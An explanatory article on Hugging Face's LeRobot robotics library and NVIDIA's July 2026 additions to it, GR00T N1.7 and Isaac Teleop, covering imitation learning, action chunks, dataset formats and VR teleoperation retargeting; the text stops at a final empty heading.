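# NVIDIA's Robotics Tools in Hugging Face's LeRobot Library

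## What is LeRobot, and how do robots learn from demonstrations?

On 7 July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, announced two additions to LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. The first, GR00T N1.7, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The second, Isaac Teleop, is software that lets a person record examples for a robot by steering it. The companies plan to add a third NVIDIA tool, Cosmos 3, which predicts how a scene will change.

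LeRobot is a free Python library for collecting robot data and for training, testing and running robot policies. A policy is the program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, and in LeRobot it is a neural network. Hugging Face's developers date the code to 2024. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the library's design. Most people follow the order in Hugging Face's *LeRobot* documentation: teleoperate, record, train, deploy. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly. Each recorded run through a task is a demonstration, also called an episode or trajectory, and the policy learns by imitating a set of them.

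### Hand-written control and learned policies

For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the control program themselves. To make a robot arm pick up a cup, for example, they would write one module to estimate the cup's position from a camera image, a second to plan the arm's path using equations that describe its geometry, and a third to turn the path into motor commands. Cadene and colleagues call the equations behind such a pipeline "explicit models". This approach works well on a factory line, where the same part arrives at the same spot every time, but poorly in a kitchen, where objects and their positions vary. A small error in the estimated position can carry through the later steps and make the arm miss the cup, and the simplified equations describe friction and soft contact poorly.

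A learned policy replaces the chain with one network that takes in images and joint positions and outputs commands. Engineers don't have to write down the physics of a cup handle, but the network needs many examples to learn what they no longer specify. Cadene and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because learned policies keep improving with more data and computing power. They are describing a trend in the field, and they build tools for learned policies themselves. Their paper doesn't directly compare a learned policy with a hand-written controller.

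Robots can learn a policy from experience in two main ways, reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and a reward signal scores the results, so someone has to define the reward and accept erratic movements from a real machine while it learns. Mixed methods reduce these problems. HIL-SERL, which LeRobot includes, combines earlier data with human interventions during training, and Cadene and colleagues cite near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one to two hours of practice on a real robot. Imitation learning, in which the robot learns from demonstrations, needs no reward and avoids the erratic trial and error. It is the method behind most of what follows.

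### Behaviour cloning

The standard form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which goes back to a 1988 system by Dean Pomerleau that steered a road vehicle. At each moment of a demonstration the software records an observation *o* (camera images, joint positions and perhaps a written instruction) and the action *a* that the demonstrator took. Write π_θ(*a* | *o*) for the probability that a policy with network weights θ assigns to action *a* after observation *o*. Training looks for the weights that make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible across the whole dataset *D*:

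$$\max_\theta \sum_{(o,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

The simplest way to do this is to have the network output a single action and penalise the squared distance between that action and the demonstrator's. This amounts to the same objective if demonstrators' actions scatter in a bell curve of fixed width around a single best action, but they often don't.

Imagine a box standing between a gripper and its target. Half the demonstrators steer left around it, which we can record as −1, and half steer right, +1. The observation is the same in both cases. If the network predicts *a*, its average squared error is

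$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at *a* = 0: straight ahead, into the box. Steering left or right, as every demonstrator did, would score an error of 2, against 1 for the collision. More demonstrations do not help, because the average of a thousand good detours is still a crash.

A generative policy avoids this problem by learning the whole distribution of actions and then sampling from it. It can put half its probability on left, half on right and almost none in the middle. LeRobot's policies do this with several techniques from image generation. ACT, a small and popular policy, uses a variational autoencoder, in which a hidden variable can account for differences in how people performed the same task. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until an action remains. Two larger models, π0 and SmolVLA, use flow matching,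 which learns how to move random numbers towards plausible actions. GR00T N1.7 also uses flow matching.

A generative policy is still trained only on the situations that demonstrators encountered. If the robot drifts a little off course, its observations will be unlike any in the training data, and the policy's next action may be worse. Good datasets therefore include some variety and examples of recovering from errors, and developers often record corrections for the situations where a policy fails.

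### Action chunks

A policy that drew a new action from the distribution thirty times a second could go left, then right, and hit the box. To avoid this, the policy predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements produced at once (*a*_t, *a*_{t+1}, and so on for *H* steps). One draw then commits the robot to one side of the box for the length of the chunk. All the behaviour-cloning policies in LeRobot predict action chunks. Cadene and colleagues give a training example that uses 16 actions, a tenth of a second apart, with the last 1.4 seconds ahead.

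Chunks also make slow networks usable. On an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, Cadene and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds for one prediction by ACT and about 209 milliseconds for π0. A robot that takes 30 commands a second needs a new one every 33 milliseconds, so π0 could not keep up if it predicted one action at a time. With chunks, the robot can carry out one batch of movements while the network computes the next. But the later movements in a chunk are based on an old picture. If somebody shifts the box halfway through, the robot carries on as planned until a new prediction arrives.

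### Embodiments and post-training

The numbers in an action apply only to a particular robot body, which roboticists call an embodiment. An action for the SO-101, the low-cost, partly 3D-printed arm that Hugging Face calls its flagship, consists of six numbers: two for the shoulder, one for the elbow, two for the wrist and one for the gripper. The Franka Panda, a research arm common in universities, has seven joints plus a gripper, and a humanoid with fingered hands needs dozens of values. Camera positions also differ between robots. A policy trained on one of these robots therefore will not run on another without adaptation.

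A small policy such as ACT learns from scratch for each robot and task. Cadene and colleagues report that as few as 50 demonstrations can train an ACT policy that performs well, but the user must retrain it whenever the experimental conditions change.

The alternative is to start with a model that others have already trained on many tasks, and often many embodiments, and train it further on a modest set of demonstrations from one's own robot. This second stage is called post-training, or fine-tuning. The large models adapted this way are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Because the instruction is an input, one network can handle several tasks, such as "pick up the red cube" and "open the drawer". GR00T N1.7 is a VLA meant to be fine-tuned this way.

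### What the library contains

LeRobot covers four jobs that robotics groups used to handle with separate, often home-made, software: motor control, data, policies and deployment.

For motor control, LeRobot gives every supported robot the same small interface, with one operation that reads an observation and another that sends an action. The interface is built on code for motors from Feetech and Dynamixel, two makers of inexpensive actuators. The usual SO-101 set-up for teleoperation has two arms. A person moves the "leader" by hand, the software reads its joint positions, and the "follower" copies them. A trained policy sends actions to the follower through the same operation used during teleoperation. Recording and deployment therefore use the same action format, which removes one common source of mismatch between training and use.

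The data tools record demonstrations and share them through Hugging Face's website, the Hub. The library also includes implementations of policies ranging in size from ACT (52 million parameters) through Diffusion Policy (263 million) and SmolVLA (450 million) to π0 (3.5 billion). A user can train one from scratch in under 100 lines of code or download a trained version. Deployment software runs the policy either on the robot or on a stronger computer nearby, which sends the movements to the robot. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) release notes, people used to deploy policies by adapting the recording command; the July release added a separate deployment command, with a mode that lets a person take over when the robot errs and record the correction.

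LeRobot also connects to simulators, mainly for testing. Cadene and colleagues prefer to train on real-world data because simulation handles contact-rich tasks poorly, so the library depends heavily on recorded demonstrations.

### The LeRobotDataset format

Before LeRobot, research groups released robot data as TensorFlow Datasets, as ROS bags (log files from the Robot Operating System) or in their own JSON layouts. Anyone who wanted to train on several of these datasets had to write a converter for each and work out how each group named its columns and aligned its camera images with its joint readings. Many recorded their own data instead. LeRobot introduced LeRobotDataset to store all of this data in a single format.

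Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* documentation gives a sample command that records five attempts at "Grab the black cube" with an SO-101 and one camera at 30 frames a second. If each attempt lasts ten seconds, the resulting dataset holds three kinds of thing:

- A table with 1,500 rows, one per frame, in the compact Parquet file format. Each row has the arm's measured joint positions, the action the person commanded and a timestamp.
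- Video from the camera, in ordinary MP4 files. With more cameras there would be a separate set of files for each.
- Metadata: the name and shape of every column, the frame rate, the task in words, the point where each episode starts and ends, and the mean, spread and range of every quantity. Training software uses those last figures to put all the joints on a common scale.

Version 3.0, released in October 2025 with Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.4.0*, packs many episodes into each file and uses metadata to locate each one. Version 2 stored every episode in separate files, which becomes unwieldy with hundreds of thousands of episodes. Version 3 also supports streaming, so a training run can fetch frames from the Hub as needed without first copying the whole dataset to disk.

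Recent datasets in this format vary widely. LeRobot's *FineART* contains about 40,500 episodes of two-armed manipulation recorded by four cameras, with labels for the subtask under way at each moment. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) records people rather than robots. It contains video from six cameras that people wore while they worked, along with the tracked positions of their heads and hands, and at about 127 terabytes, few users could store it. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Only 600 of its 3,718 episodes are human demonstrations, and the rest are attempts by trained policies, each labeled with its outcome.

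Datasets that share a file format are not necessarily interchangeable. Two datasets can both have a column called "action", but one may store joint angles and the other the gripper's position in space. The metadata can identify such differences if contributors fill it in. Cadene and colleagues found 2,370 datasets that did not record which robot had produced them, and they call these faulty.

### How much data people have shared

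Cadene and colleagues report that by September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the format. Their breakdown by robot shows that the total combines two quite different groups. The last column here is calculated by division.

| Robot | Datasets | Episodes | Episodes per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-100 (the SO-101's predecessor) | 5,161 | 78,510 | about 15 |
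| SO-101 | 3,965 | 58,299 | about 15 |
| Franka Panda | 588 | 926,776 | about 1,600 |
| xArm | 74 | 450,329 | about 6,100 |

The two SO arms account for more than half of the datasets, but these are typically tiny, perhaps an evening's work by one person. Most of the episodes come from laboratory arms such as the Panda, through large academic collections that volunteers converted to the format. People also download the laboratory data far more often, with 1.9 million downloads for Panda data compared with about 320,000 for SO-101 data. The total of 16,000 datasets is therefore good evidence that many people have taken up the tools, but weaker evidence of how much useful training data there is.

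Newer counts point to very fast growth, but they cover robotics datasets in every format, so they don't show LeRobotDataset's share. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) put the number of robotics datasets on Hugging Face at 26,991 in 2025, up from 1,145 in 2024. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gave a fifteenfold rise over the past twelve months. The two most downloaded robotics datasets of the preceding 30 days, each with over 900,000 downloads, came from large institutions, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and Peking University.

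The best evidence that other people can use the small community datasets is *MolmoAct2* (2026), which introduces a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's training data includes 1,222 public LeRobot datasets that 377 users recorded on SO-100 and SO-101 arms. The team first discarded datasets with missing or corrupt fields, then recordings of policy tests, then data with unsuitable licences or software versions, and finally anything that scored below an automatic quality threshold. The team wanted the remaining data for its variety, since several hundred homes and workshops contain more kinds of table, lighting and object than one laboratory does.

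The quantities are still small by the standards of large-scale training. *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists 21,500 LeRobot trajectories from the SO-101 in a training mixture of 2.87 million, or about 0.7 per cent.

### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Cadene and colleagues name three shortcomings, two of which are gaps in coverage. LeRobot supports a practical but incomplete set of arms, grippers and sensors. It went from three robot set-ups to eight during 2025, and they consider a similar pace essential. Its selection of learning methods is also incomplete. Both gaps have since narrowed. The Hugging Face project page now lists the Unitree G1, a full humanoid, among the supported robots, and the July release added several families of policy.

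The third shortcoming is speed. The library did not apply optimisations that make large models run quickly, such as storing a network's weights at lower precision. In the team's tests on a 2021 MacBook Pro, π0 did not finish a single prediction within five seconds, while ACT took less than a fifth of a second. A hobbyist with an ordinary laptop could therefore run ACT, the smaller policy, but not π0. GR00T N1.7, with 3 billion parameters, is close to π0 in size.

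## What did NVIDIA and Hugging Face add in July 2026?

LeRobot users gained one new model from NVIDIA, GR00T N1.7, and one new way to steer a robot, Isaac Teleop. The model is built into the library, but Isaac Teleop is example code that users download and install separately. Both companies published details on 7 July. NVIDIA's announcement covers only its own tools, old and new, while Hugging Face's release notes cover everything that changed in LeRobot 0.6.0. The table sorts the tools by their status in the announcement and shows where each appears in the release notes.

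| Tool | What it does | Status on 7 July | In the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | Turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements | New | One of five policies under the heading "VLAs" |
| Isaac Teleop | Lets a person steer a robot, for example with a virtual-reality (VR) controller, and record the result | New | One item under "Community & ecosystem" |
| Cosmos 3 | Predicts how a scene will change and can generate training data | Planned "soon" | Absent |
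| Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | Simulate robots, to produce data and to train and test policies | Already connected | Absent |
| Isaac Lab-Arena | Builds simulated environments for training and testing general-purpose policies | Already connected | Counted among nine families of benchmarks |
| Jetson Thor with Reachy 2 | Runs VLAs on an open-source humanoid, using NVIDIA's computer for robots | Already connected | Absent |
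| NVIDIA's physical AI dataset | Supplies real and simulated examples for training | Already connected | Absent |

The dataset contains more than 350,000 trajectories and 57 million grasps. A grasp describes only one way to hold an object, so it contains much less than a full demonstration. NVIDIA says the dataset has been downloaded over 15 million times and calls it the largest open-source dataset for physical AI, its term for AI that acts in the physical world, but doesn't say by what measure. The number of trajectories is about two and a half times the number of SO-100 and SO-101 episodes that people had shared by September 2025, but less than half the Franka Panda total. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the trajectories come from real robots, which matters for contact-rich tasks.

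### What users received

GR00T N1.7 is fully integrated into LeRobot. A single command, `pip install 'lerobot[groot]'`, installs the library with everything the model needs, and users can load NVIDIA's published weights directly. Hugging Face's developers compared their version with NVIDIA's original code and report that the same inputs produce the same outputs. A newsletter article, *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*, dates the model's release to April 2026, about three months before LeRobot added it.

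GR00T N1.7 replaced the older GR00T N1.5 in the library, and anyone who still needs N1.5 has to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1. NVIDIA does not mention this in its announcement. A team that had fine-tuned N1.5 for its own robot had to either repeat the training with N1.7 or go without the new features of 0.6.0. LeRobot skipped N1.6, the version NVIDIA compares with N1.7 in its own tutorial.

Isaac Teleop is less closely integrated with LeRobot. It is in the source repository but not in the package that most people install, although Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf described both tools in the announcement as "in LeRobot today". According to Hugging Face's *Isaac Teleop* documentation, users have to copy the repository, install LeRobot from source and then add NVIDIA's own `isaacteleop` package, which runs only on Linux.

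The example is also narrower than NVIDIA's framework. It controls only the SO-101 robot and accepts input from a VR controller or an SO-101 leader arm. The leader arm also requires users to compile a plug-in from NVIDIA's source code. NVIDIA's framework can also take input from motion-tracking gloves and from hand and full-body tracking, which Hugging Face describes as the natural next devices for LeRobot. The example saves its recordings as a LeRobotDataset, so NVIDIA's description of a tool that captures demonstrations in a standard format for sharing is accurate for this one arm.

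NVIDIA presents GR00T N1.7 as a model for humanoid robots, but the LeRobot example moves only the SO-101, so it doesn't let someone steer a real humanoid with a headset. For humanoid development, NVIDIA directs readers to a tutorial in which the developer builds a simulated environment with Isaac Lab-Arena, records demonstrations with Isaac Teleop and then converts them to LeRobot's format.

NVIDIA also calls GR00T N1.7 "the first open and commercially viable robot foundation model". A foundation model is one trained broadly enough for others to adapt. The tutorial describes it more narrowly as the first open and commercially usable VLA for general humanoid skills. This is easier to defend, because LeRobot already included other open VLAs, such as SmolVLA. NVIDIA names expensive data and computing among the obstacles developers face, but it gives no figure for what the new tools would save.

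Trade coverage added little. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026), published a day later, follows NVIDIA's text closely and includes the same quotation from Wolf. Its staff writers wrote more cautiously that the companies "hope" to bring Cosmos 3 to LeRobot, and called the dataset "large" rather than the largest. But they repeated the "first open and commercially viable" line as fact. The article doesn't mention the removal of N1.5 or the separate installation of Isaac Teleop. It also has no outside comment or test of the tools, so it is evidence only of what the companies announced.

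### The partnership since 2024

Much of the July list follows a plan from November 2024, when the two companies announced their collaboration at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Munich. Vadrevu, in *Hugging Face and NVIDIA to Accelerate Open-Source AI Robotics Research and Development*, set out the workflow they had in mind:

1. Collect demonstrations by teleoperation and in Isaac Lab, which runs many simulated scenes in parallel on graphics processors.
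2. Store the data as a LeRobotDataset.
3. Train a policy by imitation, using additional data generated with an NVIDIA tool called GR00T-Mimic.
4. Test the policy in simulation.
5. Run it on a real robot with one of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers.

At that stage, the companies had demonstrated a robot picking up objects while LeRobot ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, and the other parts came later.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model came first, in LeRobot 0.4.0, released in October 2025. Until then, developers had to work with separate codebases, different dataset formats and custom hardware interfaces, as Hugging Face's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T in LeRobot* (2025) explains. With the model in LeRobot, they could train it on their own recordings and compare it with π0 or SmolVLA using the same data and tests.

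The same article reports that the LeRobot version performed on par with NVIDIA's original, based on three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. LeRobot's version succeeded 82, 99 and 82 per cent of the time, against 92, 92 and 76 per cent for the original. The averages, about 88 and 87 per cent, support the claim overall, although LeRobot's version was ten percentage points behind on the first group. (The article gives the original's average as 76 per cent, which does not match its own figures.) The check that Hugging Face describes for N1.7 is more direct because it compares outputs. Two versions of a model can have similar success rates while behaving differently, but this is unlikely if their outputs are identical.

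The testing stage followed in January 2026, when the companies connected Isaac Lab-Arena to LeRobot. Developers can register an Arena environment in EnvHub, Hugging Face's collection of shared simulation environments, and run NVIDIA's or other developers' policies in it. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.5.0* (2026), from March, presents environments that load straight from the Hub as a main feature of the release, along with support for LeRobot's first humanoid, the Unitree G1.

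Isaac Teleop then covered part of the first stage, data collection, in July 2026. By then, each stage of the 2024 plan had at least one NVIDIA tool that worked with LeRobot in some form. Hugging Face's audience had also grown, from more than 5 million researchers and developers in 2024, according to Vadrevu, to 16 million "AI builders", according to NVIDIA's announcement. The announcement also says NVIDIA has 3 million robotics developers of its own. Two months later, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face.

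### The rest of version 0.6.0

Most of the July release has nothing to do with the announcement. Hugging Face's main additions from elsewhere were:

- **World models:** VLA-JEPA, LingBot-VA and FastWAM, three policies that learn to predict the future as part of their training.
- **Other policies:** MolmoAct2, EO-1 and EVO1, which are VLAs, and Multitask DiT, a smaller policy that also follows written instructions.
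- **Reward models:** Robometer and TOPReward, which watch a video of a robot and estimate whether it has completed its task.
- **Benchmarks:** six sets of simulated tests, covering such things as kitchen work, two-armed manipulation and memory.
- **Data tools:** support for depth cameras, automatic labelling of the steps within an episode, and loading of video data at up to twice the previous speed.
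- **Training and deployment:** a way to split a large model across several graphics processors, training on rented computers, and the new deployment command.

The release notes list ten models as new or upgraded. Hugging Face credits only one of them, GR00T N1.7, to NVIDIA, but the newsletter article calls it the "marquee model" of the release. NVIDIA's role is also larger than the model count suggests, because most of this software needs a graphics processor. Hugging Face gives reference training times for machines with NVIDIA chips, ranging from one RTX 4090 to four H100s, and rents out machines with NVIDIA chips ranging from a T4 to eight H200s.

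### Changes up to December 2026

After 0.6.0, Hugging Face released version 0.6.1, the stable version named in its *LeLab* guide, and then 0.7.0 on 5 November 2026. The package page for 0.7.0 lists Cosmos 3 among the world models, so the companies carried out the planned part of their announcement within four months.

LeRobot also added other models over the same period. Shortly before the July release, Hugging Face's project page listed one world model. Version 0.6.0 brought the number to three, and version 0.7.0 lists seven. The list of VLAs grew from 10 to 15 between July and November, and GR00T N1.7 is the only NVIDIA model among them.

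One of the new world models competes directly with NVIDIA's. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts both a robot's next actions and the resulting scene. The company, better known for image generation, reports a record success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard that NVIDIA researchers host. Hugging Face included the model in LeRobot 0.7.0, about two months after agreeing to be bought by NVIDIA.

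People who want to control a robot with a VR headset can use a Meta Quest plug-in instead of Isaac Teleop. The 0.7.0 page lists it among the plug-ins that LeRobot's users maintain, and these work with the ordinary recording command.

Version 0.7.0 still uses GR00T N1.7, which is no longer NVIDIA's newest version of GR00T. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0, a new version of its simulation framework, at CoRL in Austin on 9 November, four days after 0.7.0 was released.

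## How does Isaac Teleop turn hand movements into training data?

Isaac Teleop and the LeRobot code around it convert hand positions from a VR controller into the joint commands that an SO-101 policy learns from. This happens many times a second, and LeRobot saves the commands as demonstrations.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* documentation divides the framework into three parts. The device interface reads headsets, gloves, pedals and body trackers, and timestamps their readings consistently. The retargeting interface turns those readings into commands that a robot built differently from the person can carry out. The data interface sets a standard layout for the readings, records them and plays them back.

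NVIDIA's *Retargeting Interface* guide describes retargeting as a graph. Source nodes supply raw data such as a controller's position, retargeters transform it, and a final step arranges the results into one list of numbers, called the action. The numbers must be in the order the robot uses. NVIDIA warns that a mismatch causes "silent control errors", where the software keeps running while, for example, the elbow receives the number meant for the wrist.

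LeRobot's SO-101 example uses only some of this. It gets the controller readings from NVIDIA's device interface and does most of the conversion in LeRobot's own code. LeRobot already used much of that code for steering a robot with a phone. To add another device, a developer would write a new reader and mapping step and keep the rest.

### From the headset to the robot's coordinates

Suppose a person wearing a Meta Quest 3 headset wants to move a robot's gripper 5 cm forward and 2 cm down. The headset tracks the pose (position and orientation) of the controller in the person's hand. CloudXR, NVIDIA's streaming software, sends the pose over the local network to a Linux computer. CloudXR also provides a runtime on that computer for OpenXR, the standard way for programs to read VR devices from different manufacturers.

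According to NVIDIA's *Setting up Isaac Teleop with CloudXR*, users connect a Quest 3 or Pico 4 Ultra by opening a web page in the headset's browser and entering the computer's address, while Apple Vision Pro users have to build an app on a Mac. NVIDIA recommends a dedicated Wi-Fi 6 router and notes that many institutional networks stop devices from reaching one another. NVIDIA also calls for an RTX 5090-class graphics card and 64 GB of memory for running a simulated scene at 45 frames a second, but a real arm needs no simulated scene. Once the user has accepted NVIDIA's licence, LeRobot's example starts CloudXR automatically, which takes about 30 seconds.

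Each reading contains the controller's position, its orientation and two values between 0 and 1, one for the grip button under the fingers and one for the trigger. The position is in the headset's coordinates, where height runs along the *y* axis. A fixed transformation converts it to the SO-101's coordinates, which start at the arm's base and have height along *z*. If the transformation is wrong for the way the person is facing, moving the hand forward may send the arm sideways, and the user has to adjust the transformation.

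### The clutch

In the robot's coordinates, the controller is now at (0.10, 0.20, 0.30) m and the gripper is 27 cm away at (0.20, 0, 0.15) m. The simplest rule, sending the gripper to the controller's position, would make the arm lunge across that distance as soon as the person switched it on.

The clutch avoids this by measuring movement from the moment of engagement. When the person squeezes the grip button past a threshold (0.5 in Hugging Face's sample settings), the software stores the controller's position, *p*₀, and the gripper's position, *p*_home. From then on it computes

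$$p_{\text{target}} = p_{\text{home}} + (p_{\text{ctrl}} - p_0)$$

At the moment of engagement the controller is still at *p*₀, so the bracket is zero and the arm stays where it is. Then the hand moves to (0.15, 0.20, 0.28) m:

$$p_{\text{target}} = (0.20,\,0,\,0.15) + (0.05,\,0,\,-0.02) = (0.25,\,0,\,0.13)$$

The gripper's target has moved 5 cm forward and 2 cm down, just as the hand did. The hand was 20 cm to one side throughout, but this didn't affect the target's movement.

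If the person can't reach any further, they can release the grip, bring their hand back and squeeze again, like lifting a computer mouse and putting it back down in the middle of the mat. Each squeeze stores a new *p*₀ and *p*_home. The software calculates *p*_home from the arm's measured joint angles, so the arm doesn't jump even if somebody pushed it while the grip was released.

NVIDIA's *Retargeters* documentation gives a more general formula, *p*_home + *s* · *R* · (*p*_ctrl − *p*₀). The factor *s* scales the movement; at 0.5, moving the hand 10 cm would move the gripper 5 cm. The rotation *R* accounts for a robot whose base is turned relative to the room. In LeRobot's example, the readings are already in the robot's coordinates, so *R* is not needed.

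Orientation works in a similar way. Hugging Face describes the controller's rotation as relative to engagement and expressed in the robot's base frame. With orientations written as rotation matrices, that amounts to

$$R_{\text{target}} = (R_{\text{ctrl}}\,R_0^{-1})\,R_{\text{home}}$$

The bracket is the hand's turn since engagement, measured about the robot's fixed axes, and the formula applies that turn to the gripper's starting orientation. The order of multiplication determines which axes the turn is measured about. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) presents a handheld device that can also steer a robot, and its formula, *R*_home *R*₀⁻¹ *R*_ctrl, measures the turn about the tool's own axes. With that device, twisting the hand about its own long axis twists the gripper about the gripper's long axis, whichever way each was pointing at the start. With LeRobot's formula, when the hand turns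 about the room's vertical, the gripper's target orientation turns about the vertical too.

The software treats *R*_home differently, storing the last orientation it commanded rather than the one the arm reached. The two often differ because the SO-101 follows orientation commands loosely. If the person asked for a 30° tilt and the wrist reached only 20°, storing the measured value would lose 10° at every new squeeze.

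### Safety limits

The grip button is also a hold-to-run switch. While nobody is squeezing it, the software sends the arm's measured joint positions back as the command, so the arm stays in place. The exception is at start-up, when by default the arm moves to a reset pose in the middle of its range before anybody has touched the grip. Users can turn this off.

While the arm is running, LeRobot checks each new target before acting on it. If the target has moved more than 10 cm since the previous frame, the software shortens the step and issues a warning. It doesn't stop with an error, because a crash mid-movement would leave the arm uncontrolled. At 30 frames a second, the limit would allow 3 metres a second, so it doesn't restrict ordinary movement. Hugging Face's developers intend it mainly for tracking glitches, when the headset briefly reports the controller in the wrong place.

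LeRobot also keeps the gripper's target inside a box. The box extends a metre from the base in each horizontal direction, which is very loose for a small desktop arm, but its floor is at table height to protect the table from the gripper. If the hand drops far enough to put the target at a height of −0.04 m, LeRobot changes the height to 0. The box doesn't account for objects on the table, such as a mug, and it limits only the gripper's target, not the path of the elbow.

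### From a target to joint angles

The software now has a position and an orientation for the gripper, but the motors need joint angles. Forward kinematics calculates the gripper's pose from known joint angles, which is straightforward geometry. Inverse kinematics finds joint angles that reach a given pose. It is harder because there may be several solutions, such as elbow high or elbow low, or none.

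LeRobot uses a solver called Placo. With *q* for the joint angles, *p*(*q*) for the resulting gripper position and *e*(*q*) for the error in orientation, the solver minimises something of roughly this form:

$$\lVert p(q) - p_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert e(q) \rVert^2, \qquad w = 0.01$$

Because orientation has only a small weight, *w*, the search prioritizes position when it can't match both. Each search starts from the previous solution, which keeps the joint angles continuous from one frame to the next.

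The SO-101 needs this compromise because a full pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and the arm has only five joints besides the gripper. Only the base joint turns about a vertical axis. The shoulder, elbow and wrist hinges bend within one upright plane, and the last joint rolls the gripper about its own length. Suppose the gripper is at (0.25, 0, 0.13) m, pointing forward, and the person turns their hand 30° to the left. The arm could match that turn only by rotating its base, which would move the gripper about 12 cm to the left of its target. The solver therefore keeps the position and reproduces little of the turn. A user can raise *w*, but Hugging Face warns that too high a value interferes with reaching the right position.

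In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA handles the same arm differently. The solver uses only position, and a separate retargeter extracts the controller's roll and sends it straight to the wrist-roll joint. The user controls roll directly, but turning the controller to face another way also changes the roll angle. NVIDIA considers this acceptable for someone seated and facing forward.

LeRobot controls the gripper directly from the trigger, without a solver. It reads the trigger as a closedness *c* between 0 (open) and 1 (closed) and moves the jaw to (1 − *c*) × 100, where 100 is fully open. Pressing the trigger halfway closes the jaw halfway, to 50.

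### What the dataset records

Hugging Face supplies a recording script that accepts the same devices and saves the commanded joint positions in a LeRobotDataset. If the 5 cm movement takes half a second at 30 frames a second, it fills 15 rows of the dataset. Each row stores the action as the SO-101's usual six numbers, as in a recording made with a leader arm. A policy trained on the data can run without VR equipment.

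Saving commands rather than measured positions matters when the robot has to push. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared teleoperation with kinesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the arm through the task by hand. One task was to press the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle. Kinesthetic teaching recorded where the arm went but not how hard it pressed, and the robot's first try at replaying the recorded positions failed. The team had to add a correction that made the actions jerky, and the resulting policy did worse than those trained on teleoperated data. In teleoperation, a person can command a point below the top of the pump, so the recorded command includes the push.

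Saving joint angles rather than gripper poses is a trade-off. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed wheeled robot and trained policies on teleoperated data in both forms. Policies that output joint angles averaged 86.3 per cent progress on three tasks, compared with 78.7 per cent for policies that output poses. The team still chose poses because demonstrations recorded without a robot contain no joint angles.

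Outside LeRobot, Isaac Teleop's data interface records in a log format called MCAP, and Isaac Lab saves demonstrations as HDF5 files. People who collect data in either format have to convert it before training in LeRobot.

### Leader arms and tracked hands

Most of these steps are unnecessary with a leader arm. The SO-101 leader has the same joints as the follower, so the software copies each joint angle directly, without a clutch or inverse kinematics. At start-up, the follower moves gradually to the leader's position, and it holds still if the leader's signal stops. LeRobot already offered the same joint-by-joint copying without Isaac Teleop.

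A leader arm also prevents some mistakes. *U-ARM* (2025), a paper on low-cost leader arms, explains that the device physically limits the operator to movements the robot can carry out. Someone holding a VR controller can ask for a wrist angle that the SO-101 can't reach, and will find out only by watching the arm. But a leader arm suits only robots built like it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, says VR controllers are easy to move between robots because they are largely independent of the robot's shape.

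A robot hand with fingers needs another kind of retargeting. Headsets and gloves can report 26 joints for each human hand. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab documentation lists simulated tasks that convert those 26 joints into 11 joint values for a Fourier hand or 12 for an Inspire hand. The human and robot joints don't correspond, so the software can't copy angles from one to the other. It searches for robot joint angles that reproduce the person's hand pose, using the fingertips as reference points. NVIDIA's sample settings include a scaling factor of 1.2 for differences in hand size and a filter that smooths out jitter. The developer must mark the reference points at the robot's fingertips. If they are halfway along the fingers, the search matches the wrong part of the hand, and the robot's fingers may not meet in a pinch.

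NVIDIA also has a cruder method for the Unitree G1 humanoid's three-fingered, seven-joint hand. On a VR controller, the trigger bends the index finger, the grip button bends the middle finger, and either one bends the thumb. NVIDIA suggests this method for quick prototypes and recommends hand tracking or gloves when controlling individual fingers matters.

### Which devices work with LeRobot

NVIDIA's framework supports the fingered hands, but the LeRobot example does not yet. Hugging Face gives no date for the devices the table lists as possible next additions.

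| Device | What it supplies | Isaac Teleop | LeRobot's SO-101 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR controller | Pose of the hand, trigger, grip button | Yes | Yes |
| SO-101 leader arm | Joint angles | Yes | Yes, after compiling a plug-in |
| Headset hand tracking | 26 joints per hand | Yes | Possible next device |
| Manus gloves | Finger joints (wrist position needs a separate tracker) | Yes | Possible next device |
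| Full-body tracking | Pose of the whole body | Yes | Possible next device |
| Foot pedals | Walking, turning and hip height for a humanoid | Yes | No |

### How the devices compare

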